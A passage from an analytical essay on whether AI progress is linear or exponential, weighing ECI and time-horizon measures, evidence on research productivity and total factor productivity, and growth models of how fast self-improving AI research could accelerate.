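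Recent ECI scores are close to this line. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, and it scored 167, compared with about 166 on the trend. Epoch's September estimate of the trend was slightly lower, at 14 points a year since September 2024, which converts to a doubling every 4.3 months. METR's January figures also gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for models since 2023.

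The conversion is less exact than that match suggests. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days when only models since 2024 were counted, though in March METR corrected recent values down by up to 20%. At 89 days, one doubling would correspond to fewer than four ECI points instead of five.

No one can currently check the rule at the top of the range either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks might not solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) warns that difficulty need not keep rising with task length as it has so far, so an extrapolated curve could become much flatter or steeper.

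### What a change of scale leaves alone

Changing the scale does not change when an AI system reaches a given ability. If a system first completes a particular week-long project in March 2027, that date is the same whether researchers plot its ECI score or its time horizon. The ranking of systems also stays the same, provided the new scale always gives a more able system a higher number. A forecast that AI will be able to do a certain job by a certain year therefore depends less on the choice of scale than a claim that AI progress is exponential.

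Progress that reaches a ceiling levels off on both the Elo scale and the strength scale, because the maximum rating is also the maximum strength. Felten estimated how close chess programs were to perfect play by imagining a program that makes one mistake every two games. Against a perfect opponent, it would draw the games without a mistake, which are at least half of them, and so score at least a quarter of the points. That would put it within 200 Elo points of perfection. He cited research estimating that perfect play would rate around 3600. The best programs were then rated 3400 to 3500, and he expected progress to level off within a few years.

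Singular growth is almost as robust to a change of scale. The hyperbolic technology in the opening table (p = 2) passes every finite level before year 10. So does its base-10 logarithm, though it is only 2 at year 9.9 and 3 at year 9.99. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does, and he shows that growth that is singular on one measure is singular on every similar measure. Growth that is exponential or faster on one measure may not be on a similar one, because a quantity can outgrow every exponential while its logarithm does not.

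Some measures are not similar in Ord's sense. For example, a system fails once in ten tasks at 90% reliability, once in a hundred at 99%, and once in a thousand at 99.9%. At 100%, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, although the system has only become perfect at one kind of work. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

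Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would have an infinite time horizon. Growth in time horizons would then have to become super-exponential at some point. But on Ord's account, an infinite time horizon would show only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, however long they are. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might be far more capable. A sudden upward bend in time horizons would therefore be fairly weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

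### The case for a natural linear scale

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten answered readers who had raised the problem of scale. He accepted that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, and named the exponential version of the Elo chess rating "ExpElo". But he thought Elo was the natural measure of skill. Arpad Elo proposed it long before this debate, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. Felten saw no reason to switch to another measure for AI if the people who know chess best space its skill levels evenly in Elo points.

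ECI gives this view its strongest support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind the index, reported that ability rose linearly over time, even though its statistical model used no information about dates or computing power and so did not assume a linear trend. Lewis also points out a strange consequence of the exponential view. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. He suspects that time horizons grow exponentially largely because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder.

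That is a good reason not to read time horizons as amounts of intelligence, but it doesn't show that ECI is the right scale, and Lewis doubts there is one. The size of an ECI point depends on Epoch's assumption that test scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis thinks another curve would change only the details. He worries more that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, which could partly explain the straight line.

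One of Felten's readers went further and argued that the only real information is how the players rank against each other. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even changes in error rate can be measured in more than one way. A drop from 2% to 1% is an improvement of one percentage point, and it also halves the number of mistakes to find and correct.

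### Usefulness, research speed and power over rivals

The best scale depends on what someone wants to predict. An oil company pays for every dry well, so a linear rise in its success rate, measured in percentage points, brings roughly linear savings. For work that employers buy by the hour, the time horizon looks more relevant, but it may not carry over to messier work. The technology writer Ramez Naam used Epoch's five-point rule in September 2026 to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete four-hour benchmark tasks 80% of the time. On OpenAI's own research tasks, its models reached that success rate only for tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but a sixteenfold gap still matters when judging how useful the models are.

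For self-improvement, the important quantity is how much a more able AI speeds up research, and neither ECI nor the time horizon measures this. Suppose ECI rises by 30 points in two years, which is six steps of five points. Research ends up 1.8 times as fast if each step makes it 10% faster, and 64 times as fast if each step doubles its speed, but the ECI chart would be the same straight line in both cases. Ord adds that a time horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle, so even an infinite horizon would not obviously make each round of improvement quicker.

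Many recent models of self-improving AI avoid the problem by defining A as computational efficiency. Doubling A then means that the same computers can run twice as many AI workers, so A has a true zero and the growth exponent p has a definite meaning. But as Ord notes, such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out gains in intelligence. Computational efficiency also differs from Chollet's later (2019) definition of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. A claim that "AI" has p above or below 1 is incomplete without stating which of these quantities A represents.

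Power over rivals depends on relative ability. At 50 Elo points a year, a chess program two years ahead of its rival should score 64% of the points, whether the two are rated 2100 and 2000 or 3100 and 3000. Both programs' strength grows exponentially, but the leader's advantage stays the same. Similarly, if time horizons double every four months, a company six months ahead always has 2.8 times its rival's time horizon, even though the gap in hours keeps widening. If a contest depends on who first reaches a particular ability, such as breaking through an opponent's defences, the leader reaches it six months earlier, whichever scale is used to measure progress.

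## What the record of research and productivity shows

Chollet argues that research keeps getting harder and that progress is therefore linear. Economists can check both claims against history. There is good evidence that research keeps getting harder, but it does not follow that progress is linear. Whether productivity has in fact grown linearly depends a good deal on how far back one looks.

### How hard ideas are to find

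The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the work on chip research that Thorstad cited. The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers used to raise crop yields by 2% a year and the same 2% now takes 200, research productivity has halved. To estimate the effective number of researchers, the paper divides research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives roughly how many researchers the money could have hired.

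"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, as its main example. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each one took roughly 14% more effort than the last.

Progress in farming is easier to measure than in most fields because an ear of corn is much the same as it was fifty years ago, as Clancy points out in his newsletter on innovation research. Yields of the major crops have risen at a fairly consistent rate, while the amount of research behind them has grown several-fold. In medicine, Bloom and his co-authors compared deaths from cancer with the number of published clinical trials. For each trial published in 1985, people gained more than eight years of life per 100,000 population. By 2006,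 they gained just over one year per trial.

For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years. Relihan reports in an article for MIT Sloan that the United States must therefore double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

The economy-wide figure could partly reflect more researchers working on more products, in which case each product may have as many researchers as before and be improving just as fast. The economist Pietro Peretto built a growth model in which new firms dilute research in this way. But research effort on single products, such as chips and corn, also rose steeply, so this can't be the whole explanation.

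In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, whose survey Chollet later cited, asked scientists at leading universities to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields and say which was more important. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s above most later ones. Chemists and medical researchers saw little change or a slight improvement. Since science had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that it now produced much less progress per dollar and per scientist. But they compared individual discoveries, so their survey couldn't show whether a later decade had produced more discoveries of the same importance.

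### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the Bloom paper, questions why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Suppose a team of ten breeders adds a tonne per hectare to a crop's yield every decade. Once the yield has doubled, the same tonne is half as large a percentage gain, so measured research productivity has halved, even though a team of the same size is still adding the same amount of grain.

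For chips, measuring progress in transistors rather than percentages reverses the result. The number of transistors doubled 21 times, an increase of about two million times, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore added over 100,000 times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. By this measure, ideas became far easier to find.

The objection is much weaker for the economy as a whole. American productivity has risen by a roughly constant absolute amount each year since the Second World War (see the next sections), while research effort has multiplied. The gain per researcher has therefore fallen in both absolute and percentage terms.

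Research effort is also hard to measure. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, notes that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity and that figures from before the Second World War are usually missing. If companies now record as research the kind of work engineers once did on the factory floor, the figures overstate how much effort has grown.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 working paper that follows patenting by American firms, disputes that ideas are getting harder to find. It reports that researchers have not become less productive at generating patents and attributes weak growth to other causes. This is a useful warning against treating slow growth as proof of scarce ideas, but patents are a poor measure of progress because a firm can patent smaller and smaller ideas.

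These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the general finding. An 18-fold rise in effort is too large to be explained by how it was measured, and similar patterns appear in fields that have little in common.

### Why harder steps can still give exponential progress

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had already worked out what rising difficulty does to growth. His 1995 equation, which the opening section introduced, is

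dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher, L is research labour, and λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the staff doubles the yearly advance if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 1/2.

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant staff, progress is exponential if β is 0 and linear if β is 1. If β is 2, the yearly gain halves each time the technology doubles.

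Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

Now let research effort grow at a steady rate g. The top of the fraction grows at λg, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate is constant when the two are equal, which happens when

growth rate of A = λg/β

If the technology grows faster than this rate, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and the growth rate falls. If it grows more slowly, the growth rate rises. So for any β above 0, the technology settles into exponential growth wherever it starts. A larger β makes this growth slower but never makes it linear.

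The table shows a field whose staff doubles every ten years, with λ = 1 and β = 2.

| Year | Researchers | Level of technology | Research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 60 | 6,400 | 8 | 1/64 |

By Bloom's measure, a researcher is 64 times less productive after sixty years than at the start, yet the technology still doubles every twenty years. Chips followed the same pattern but improved much faster. Research effort doubled about every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years.

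Bloom and his co-authors also estimated β for each field, taking λ as 1. The values below are their cautious estimates, which assume that researchers' pay rose one percentage point a year faster than in the main version and so give a smaller rise in effort. The last column is calculated here from β.

| Field | Period | β | Effort needed for the same percentage growth after the technology doubles |
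| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| American farming | 1970–2007 | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Corn yields, narrow measure of research | 1969–2009 | 6.4 | 84 times |

Steps got harder in all four rows, but at very different rates. Part of the difference comes from the choice of units, since corn yields double much less often than transistor counts. A β estimated for one technology is therefore a poor guide to the β of another.

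Jones's equation is one possible explanation of steady growth. Tom Davidson compared several in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and assigned a probability of about 75% to models like Jones's. Many of the alternatives work only if some quantity has one exact value. For example, a constant research staff produces exponential growth only if β is exactly 0. The growth rate falls toward zero if β is slightly higher and rises without limit if it is slightly lower.

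Jones's explanation implies that growth depends on a supply of new researchers. The United Nations expects population growth to slow during this century. If the number of researchers grows more slowly as a result, income per person should too. If research effort stopped growing, technology in the field with β = 2 would rise only with the square root of time.

For progress to be linear while effort grows exponentially, difficulty must rise more steeply than any fixed β allows. Each equal absolute step must multiply the effort needed by the same factor, which is Chollet's cancellation premise. Bloom's figures show that difficulty rises, but not that it rises this steeply.

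### Total factor productivity and the straight line

One large body of evidence does point to linear progress. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. Economists usually write

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is now all hours worked, and A is TFP. Suppose α is 0.3, capital grows by 3%, hours by 1% and output by 3%. Capital accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, so TFP grew by the remaining 1.4%.

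Total factor productivity (TFP), often used as a stand-in for technology, is the part of output that measured inputs such as labour and capital don't explain. If the calculation ignores education, for instance, better-educated workers show up as higher TFP. TFP also rises when a country organises its work better, even without new technology.

Most growth theory assumes that total factor productivity (TFP) grows exponentially. Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues that it grows by the same amount each year. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since. That gain was 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% forty years later, when TFP had doubled. On this view, the much-discussed slowdown in American productivity is steady linear growth, which looks like a slowdown to people who expect exponential growth.

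An earlier version of the paper, by Philippon (2022), explains the test with two imaginary forecasters. George believes in exponential growth and Daniela in linear growth. Both see American data from 1947 to 1983 and predict the next 36 years. Their models fit the early data about equally well, but Daniela's forecast stays close to what happened and George's is far too high by the end.

The 2023 version repeats the comparison many times, re-estimating each model's trend every year and forecasting TFP ten or twenty years ahead. For the postwar United States, the typical ten-year error was 4.7% of average TFP for the linear model and 6.4% for the exponential one. At twenty years, the errors were 6.9% and 11.2%.

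To see whether luck could explain this, Philippon simulated 5,000 economies that grew exponentially, with the same average growth and volatility as the American economy. In about 2% of them, the linear model outperformed the exponential one by as large a margin as in the real data. Among the simulated economies whose growth slowed in the second half, the figure was 4%.

He then compared the linear and exponential models on data from 23 countries between 1890 and 2019. The linear model forecast better in all of them, and the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were on average 30% to 60% larger. Taiwan is the most striking case outside that group. Its TFP rose fivefold in nearly a straight line between 1955 and 2017, a period people call a growth miracle.

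The international results are less independent than they look. A country that is catching up can copy existing technology, and its growth usually slows as less remains to copy, whatever happens at the frontier. The yearly gain is also not constant everywhere. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, it fell after 1990 from 0.037 to 0.016 in the euro area and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan, while it rose slightly in the United States, from 0.023 to 0.027. A linear forecast for Japan made in 1990 would also have been badly wrong. The United States is the most informative case because it was arguably at the frontier throughout.

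### How strong the evidence for a line is

Ege Erdil's *Report likelihood ratios* (2022) addresses how much these results should change someone's mind. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observed data are under one model compared with the other. On American data since 1954, Erdil found a ratio of about 50 in favour of the linear model, so someone who began with even odds would end up 98% confident in it.

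Almost all of this advantage came from the models' assumptions about random fluctuations. Shocks stay the same percentage size every year in the exponential model, but the same absolute size in the linear model, so they shrink as a percentage while TFP rises. American growth became less volatile after the 1950s, which favors the linear model even if its trend is no better. When Erdil let the volatility change over time in both models, the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56, which would raise a 50% probability for the linear model to 61%.

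Erdil also compared the linear and exponential models on British data going back to the Middle Ages, giving both the same number of adjustable trends and breaks. The comparison favored the exponential model by a factor of 3,742. He distrusted a number that large because his software might have missed the best fit or his script might have had a mistake. He used it only to argue that the long record does not support the linear model.

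A later paper by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), *Is Growth Additive?*, addresses part of this criticism with a fuller test. (Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They let the trend drift in both models and, in further checks, allowed sudden breaks in the trend or the volatility. They began by giving exponential growth a 90% probability. The American data barely changed that probability until the 1970s, then shifted almost all of it to the linear model. The result held when volatility could change.

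Much of the gap between Erdil's 1.56 and this near-certainty probably comes from the forecast horizon. Erdil scored each model on its forecast for the following year, and over one year a line and a gentle curve are almost the same. The 2026 paper scored forecasts ten years ahead, over which the two can diverge. Philippon's own 2023 test was decisive at every horizon except one year. Long horizons suit the question better, but ten-year forecasts made in successive years overlap heavily, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate forecasts would. Callum Jones and colleagues discount the evidence in their calculation to allow for overconfidence.

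The country results are also a little less uniform than before. The evidence on China is ambiguous because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then took off. The text names Ireland as the exception among the 23 countries, but in a table of forecast errors the linear model does worse than the exponential one only for Greece. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, Callum Jones and colleagues make their strongest claim about the United States, where they describe growth as "conditionally additive". They also say the international data are consistent with the linear model but not with the exponential one.

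More importantly, they claim to reject the strong upward curve of the exponential model but concede that they could not reject every model with a weaker curve. Jones's equation is one such model.

### A curve between the line and the exponential

Philippon says his results suggest that β is about 1, since that value gives linear growth. But it does so only if research effort is constant. If effort grows with β at 1, the yearly gain grows too. The research workforce has expanded while the gains have stayed constant, so β has been well above 1. If the gains stayed constant forever while effort kept growing exponentially, no fixed β would be high enough to explain them, and Chollet's premise would be right for the economy as a whole.

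Ninety years may be too short to show which kind of path productivity is following. The table compares three paths, calculated for this report, that start at 1 and reach the same level after 90 years. The first is linear and gains 0.0418 a year, which is Philippon's estimate for the period since 1930 with the 1930 level set to 1. The second follows Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, where research effort grows by 4% a year and technology initially grows at the same rate. The third is exponential.

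| Years | Straight line | Jones's equation | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| 60 | 3.51 | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| 90 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| 180 | 8.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 |

On Jones's path, the growth rate falls from 4% to about 1.4% a year over the first 90 years, then settles at λg/β, or 1.33% a year. An observer of this slowdown might well draw a straight line through the technology's level over those 90 years, but after another 90 years the level is almost twice as high as the line predicts.

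The American data lie closer to the line than to this particular curve. On the curve, the average yearly gain is about 50% larger after 1990 than between 1947 and 1990, but in Philippon's figures it is only 17% larger. Assuming slower growth in research effort would bring the curve closer to the data, so the comparison doesn't rule out Jones's equation. Still, near-linear productivity growth is a fair description of the United States since the war, which Chollet could not show in 2012.

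### Breaks in the line and the very long run

Philippon's linear trend also changes slope. To extend the series back before 1890, he used British income per person, adjusted to resemble TFP, and switched to American data in 1930. He found almost no growth before about 1650, then three straight segments, each much steeper than the last. The levels below are relative to 1930, and the growth rates are calculated from his figures.

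| Period | Gain per year | Level at start and end | Growth rate at start and end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.35% to 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.9% to 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 1.0 to 4.8 | 4.2% to 0.9% |

Philippon links the breaks to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that change many industries at once. The 1650 break fits this account least well because it came before the Industrial Revolution. He suggests that people may have started working more. The size of the 1930 break is doubtful because his data switch countries that year. The American data alone still show a break in the 1930s, but the yearly gain rises about three- or fourfold instead of ninefold.

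Growth made up of straight segments, each steeper than the last, is faster than linear. In Philippon's sketch of the process, each year has a small chance, at most 1%, of starting a new era, and the yearly gain in that era is proportional to TFP when it begins. If a new era started every century, with a yearly gain of 1% of TFP at its start, TFP would double in every era, which is exponential growth in steps. The actual record was faster still, because the second era was shorter than the first and each era began with a higher growth rate than the one before. Three breaks are too few to establish a pattern, and Philippon's sketch does not explain why they should become larger or more frequent. But they make a straight line a risky forecast for a century that might contain another break.

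The acceleration is much clearer over thousands of years. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published estimates of world population going back a million years and found that, for most of that time, population grew faster the larger it was. He argued that more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy describes the same acceleration in world output, whose annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%.

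Jones's equation can produce this acceleration too. If population rises in proportion to A^m, research labour does as well, and the growth exponent becomes

p = 1 + mλ − β

Growth is then faster than exponential whenever mλ is greater than β. This can happen even as ideas keep getting harder to find, provided that each advance brings in enough new people to more than make up for it.

The loop broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Output no longer produced more researchers in the old way, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since then. (This is compatible with linear TFP since the war, because investment in capital makes income grow faster than TFP.)

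The ancient figures are rough, and extrapolating from them can produce impossible results. In a simple curve fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, output becomes infinite in 2047, much as population becomes infinite in 2026 in the 1960 model that Thorstad cites. Davidson gives more weight to the steady modern trend when forecasting the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the long acceleration when forecasting over longer periods.

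Nearly all the measurements of β come from the modern period, when the supply of researchers depended on birth rates, schools and budgets. A technology that did its own research would restore an older feedback loop, in which progress adds researchers. Bloom's finding of falling research productivity and Philippon's finding of linear growth don't rule out acceleration in that case, because both describe economies without this loop. Kremer's history shows that such a loop can more than offset rising difficulty, but it doesn't measure the two quantities that matter for AI, which are how steeply AI research gets harder and how much research labour each advance adds.

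## When AI does the research: rising difficulty against rising ability

Once AI does the research, a better AI system is also a better researcher, or lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Progress would then speed up or slow down depending on how much each improvement adds to the AI's research ability and how much harder it makes the next improvement. Philosophers argued about this comparison before anyone tried to quantify it.

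### Recalcitrance, proportionality and reinvestment

In Bostrom's ratio of effort to recalcitrance, harder research means higher recalcitrance, so each added unit of intelligence takes more effort. Suppose the AI does all the work on itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, quadratically if recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, and linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

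Under constant recalcitrance, each additional unit of intelligence takes the same effort, so each doubling takes twice the effort of the one before. Going from 200 to 400 units, for example, means adding twice as many units as going from 100 to 200.

Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's most explosive case, where recalcitrance falls, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. For example, if the first human-level AI were a computer emulation of a brain, engineers could quickly simplify it and make it faster. An AI trained on a small body of text could improve by reading the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both scenarios fairly plausible but thinks they support only a quick early burst, and he notes that Bostrom expected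 emulations to reach diminishing returns before long. That seems right, though a short burst that starts at human level could still make AI much more capable than human researchers.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers argues from a proportionality thesis, the premise that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows in proportion. If every 10% gain lets an AI design a successor at least 10% better than itself, the gains compound. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could make the thesis false, with a 10% gain producing only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. He replied that, if anything, a 10% gain in ability would bring breakthroughs and make the next gain much larger than 10%.

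Chalmers's evidence was the comparison between Turing and an average human, which Thorstad dismissed as one observation from the easiest years of computing. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers doesn't distinguish intelligence from design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate his argument in terms of design ability, but his example would then require Turing's machines to have been able to design computers, and it isn't obvious that they could. This last point is weaker against modern systems. Ord lists cases in which AI has already helped to build AI, for instance by finding better training algorithms and writing code for new systems.

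Yudkowsky, writing in 2013, asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI gains by spending its thinking ability on improving that same ability. Rising difficulty lowers these returns. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and argued for an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds", as Davidson and Houlden report in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

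Evolution is relevant because natural selection doesn't get better at designing brains as the brains improve. If brains still improved at a steady pace, the improvements can't have been getting much harder to find. But natural selection and engineers search in very different ways, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how quickly improvements get harder to find in AI research. A forecast that ranges from seconds to years also doesn't resolve most of the disagreement about take-off speed.

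### A race between difficulty and ability

A small model puts the two rates side by side. Divide AI research into steps. Step n is e^(φn) times as hard as the work at the start, and after n steps the AI is e^(αn) times as good at research. The pace of research is its ability divided by the difficulty:

dn/dt = k·e^((α−φ)n)

Here k is the initial pace, φ is how fast research gets harder, and α is how fast the AI gets better at it. The pace keeps rising if α is larger than φ, stays constant if they are equal, and keeps falling if α is smaller.

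In the table below, each step is 20% harder than the last and the first step takes a month. The rows differ only in how much each step improves the AI.

| Ability gained per step | Time for the 10th step | Time for the 50th step | Time for the first 50 steps | Research ability after 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.7 months | 4 days | 22 months | 70,000 times the start |
| 20% | 1 month | 1 month | 50 months | 9,100 times |
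| 15% | 1.5 months | 8 months | 170 months | 1,100 times |

In all three rows, research is about 7,600 times as hard by the fiftieth step as at the beginning. In the top row, infinitely many steps would still fit into 25 months. Thorstad's point that the easy discoveries go first, whoever is looking for them, concerns φ. Someone who accepts it completely still needs an estimate of α to know which row applies.

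The bottom row shows the sceptic's case, in which every step takes longer than the one before. The AI still becomes about a thousand times better at research in 14 years, because each step multiplies its ability by 1.15 even as the number of steps per year falls.

Eth and Davidson work through a version of this race in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine a fixed stock of computers running one AI, which writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

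| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 6, 18, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | each doubling is slower than the last |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 2, 2, … | steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | infinitely many doublings within 8 months |

Research gets harder in every row here too. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, so progress doesn't slow down as long as each doubling takes at most twice as many papers as the one before.

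Exact balance would be a strange coincidence if it depended only on technical facts. But Eth and Davidson suggest that people might bring it about by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with COVID restrictions. This resembles Chollet's idea that scientists and funders adjust their efforts to keep progress steady, except that the steady progress here would be exponential rather than linear.

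### AI labour in Jones's equation

Steps and papers are invented units. Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), uses quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. Let A be the computational efficiency of AI, so that doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, research labour is L = C·A, where C is the computing power that runs it. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

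dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the power law from the opening section, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. (It is also the population loop from the previous section with m = 1, because AI labour rises in direct proportion to A.)

Doubling A now doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so the growth rate rises exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

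Suppose λ is 0.6, so that twice as many AI researchers get about 52% more done. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes further gains 41% harder. The extra labour more than makes up for this, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about 15 times as long as the first, although a shortage of computing or the time needed for each round of improvement would presumably prevent this. If β is 0.75, each doubling makes further gains 68% harder, which outweighs the extra labour, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last.

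In the table, λ is 0.6 throughout and the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement and twenty roughly a millionfold.

| β | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 17 months | 5 years |
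| 1.6 | 0.375 | 0 | 2 | 85 years | 87,000 years |

Only the last row shows linear progress, which requires p = 0, or β = 1 + λ. With λ at 0.6, r would have to be as low as 0.375. Between 0.375 and 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time but the yearly gain keeps rising. Both sides of the debate tend to skip this wide range. An AI with r = 0.8 would not produce an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense, but if its first doubling took a month, it would improve a thousandfold in less than a year and a half.

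Eth and Davidson give a similar example with r = 0.7 and no duplicated work (λ = 1). If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. After ten months, AI software is about 30 times as good. They think this is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement in leading systems from software, better hardware and higher spending combined. They call this outcome a fizzle, but it would start from AI that could already do all the work of AI researchers.

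Chollet assumed that difficulty rises faster than in any row of the table. In his premise, each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the effort needed for the previous one, so difficulty grows exponentially with A instead of as a power of A. Progress can still be linear if effort grows exponentially over time, but it would be slower than linear if the effort comes from an AI workforce that grows only in proportion to A. Applying his conclusion to self-improving AI would require evidence that AI research gets harder in this particular way.

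Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound because it counts only growth in AI labour. The AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more useful than making itself cheaper to run.

### Estimating r from past research

The condition r > 1 is useful because people can estimate r before AI does its own research. In Jones's equation, a technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Dividing the first rate by the second therefore gives r without separate estimates of λ and β. If a field's workforce doubles every two years and its efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

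The figures from Bloom and his co-authors translate easily, because they assumed λ = 1, which makes r equal to 1/β. With their main estimates of β, transistors come out at 5, American farming at about 0.45 and the whole American economy at about 0.32. (The more cautious estimates in the previous section give about 0.6 for farming and 0.4 for the economy.) Hardware researchers therefore had returns well above the threshold even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar historical figure for hardware, about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. It puts the chance that a loop of AI designing better chips would accelerate at about 65%, and the chance for software alone at about 50%. (The chip loop would be slower to get going, since factories have to adopt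 each new design.)

The software estimates that others rely on most come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who worked with Epoch AI. They compared improvements in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the research effort behind them. Eth and Davidson cite their results for five areas.

| Area | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of limits) | 1.1 |
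| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold at once) | 3.5 |

Computer vision is the most relevant of the five areas because it is the closest to modern AI and Epoch had better data for it. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. The 5th to 95th percentile range for r in this area is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with either acceleration or a slowdown.

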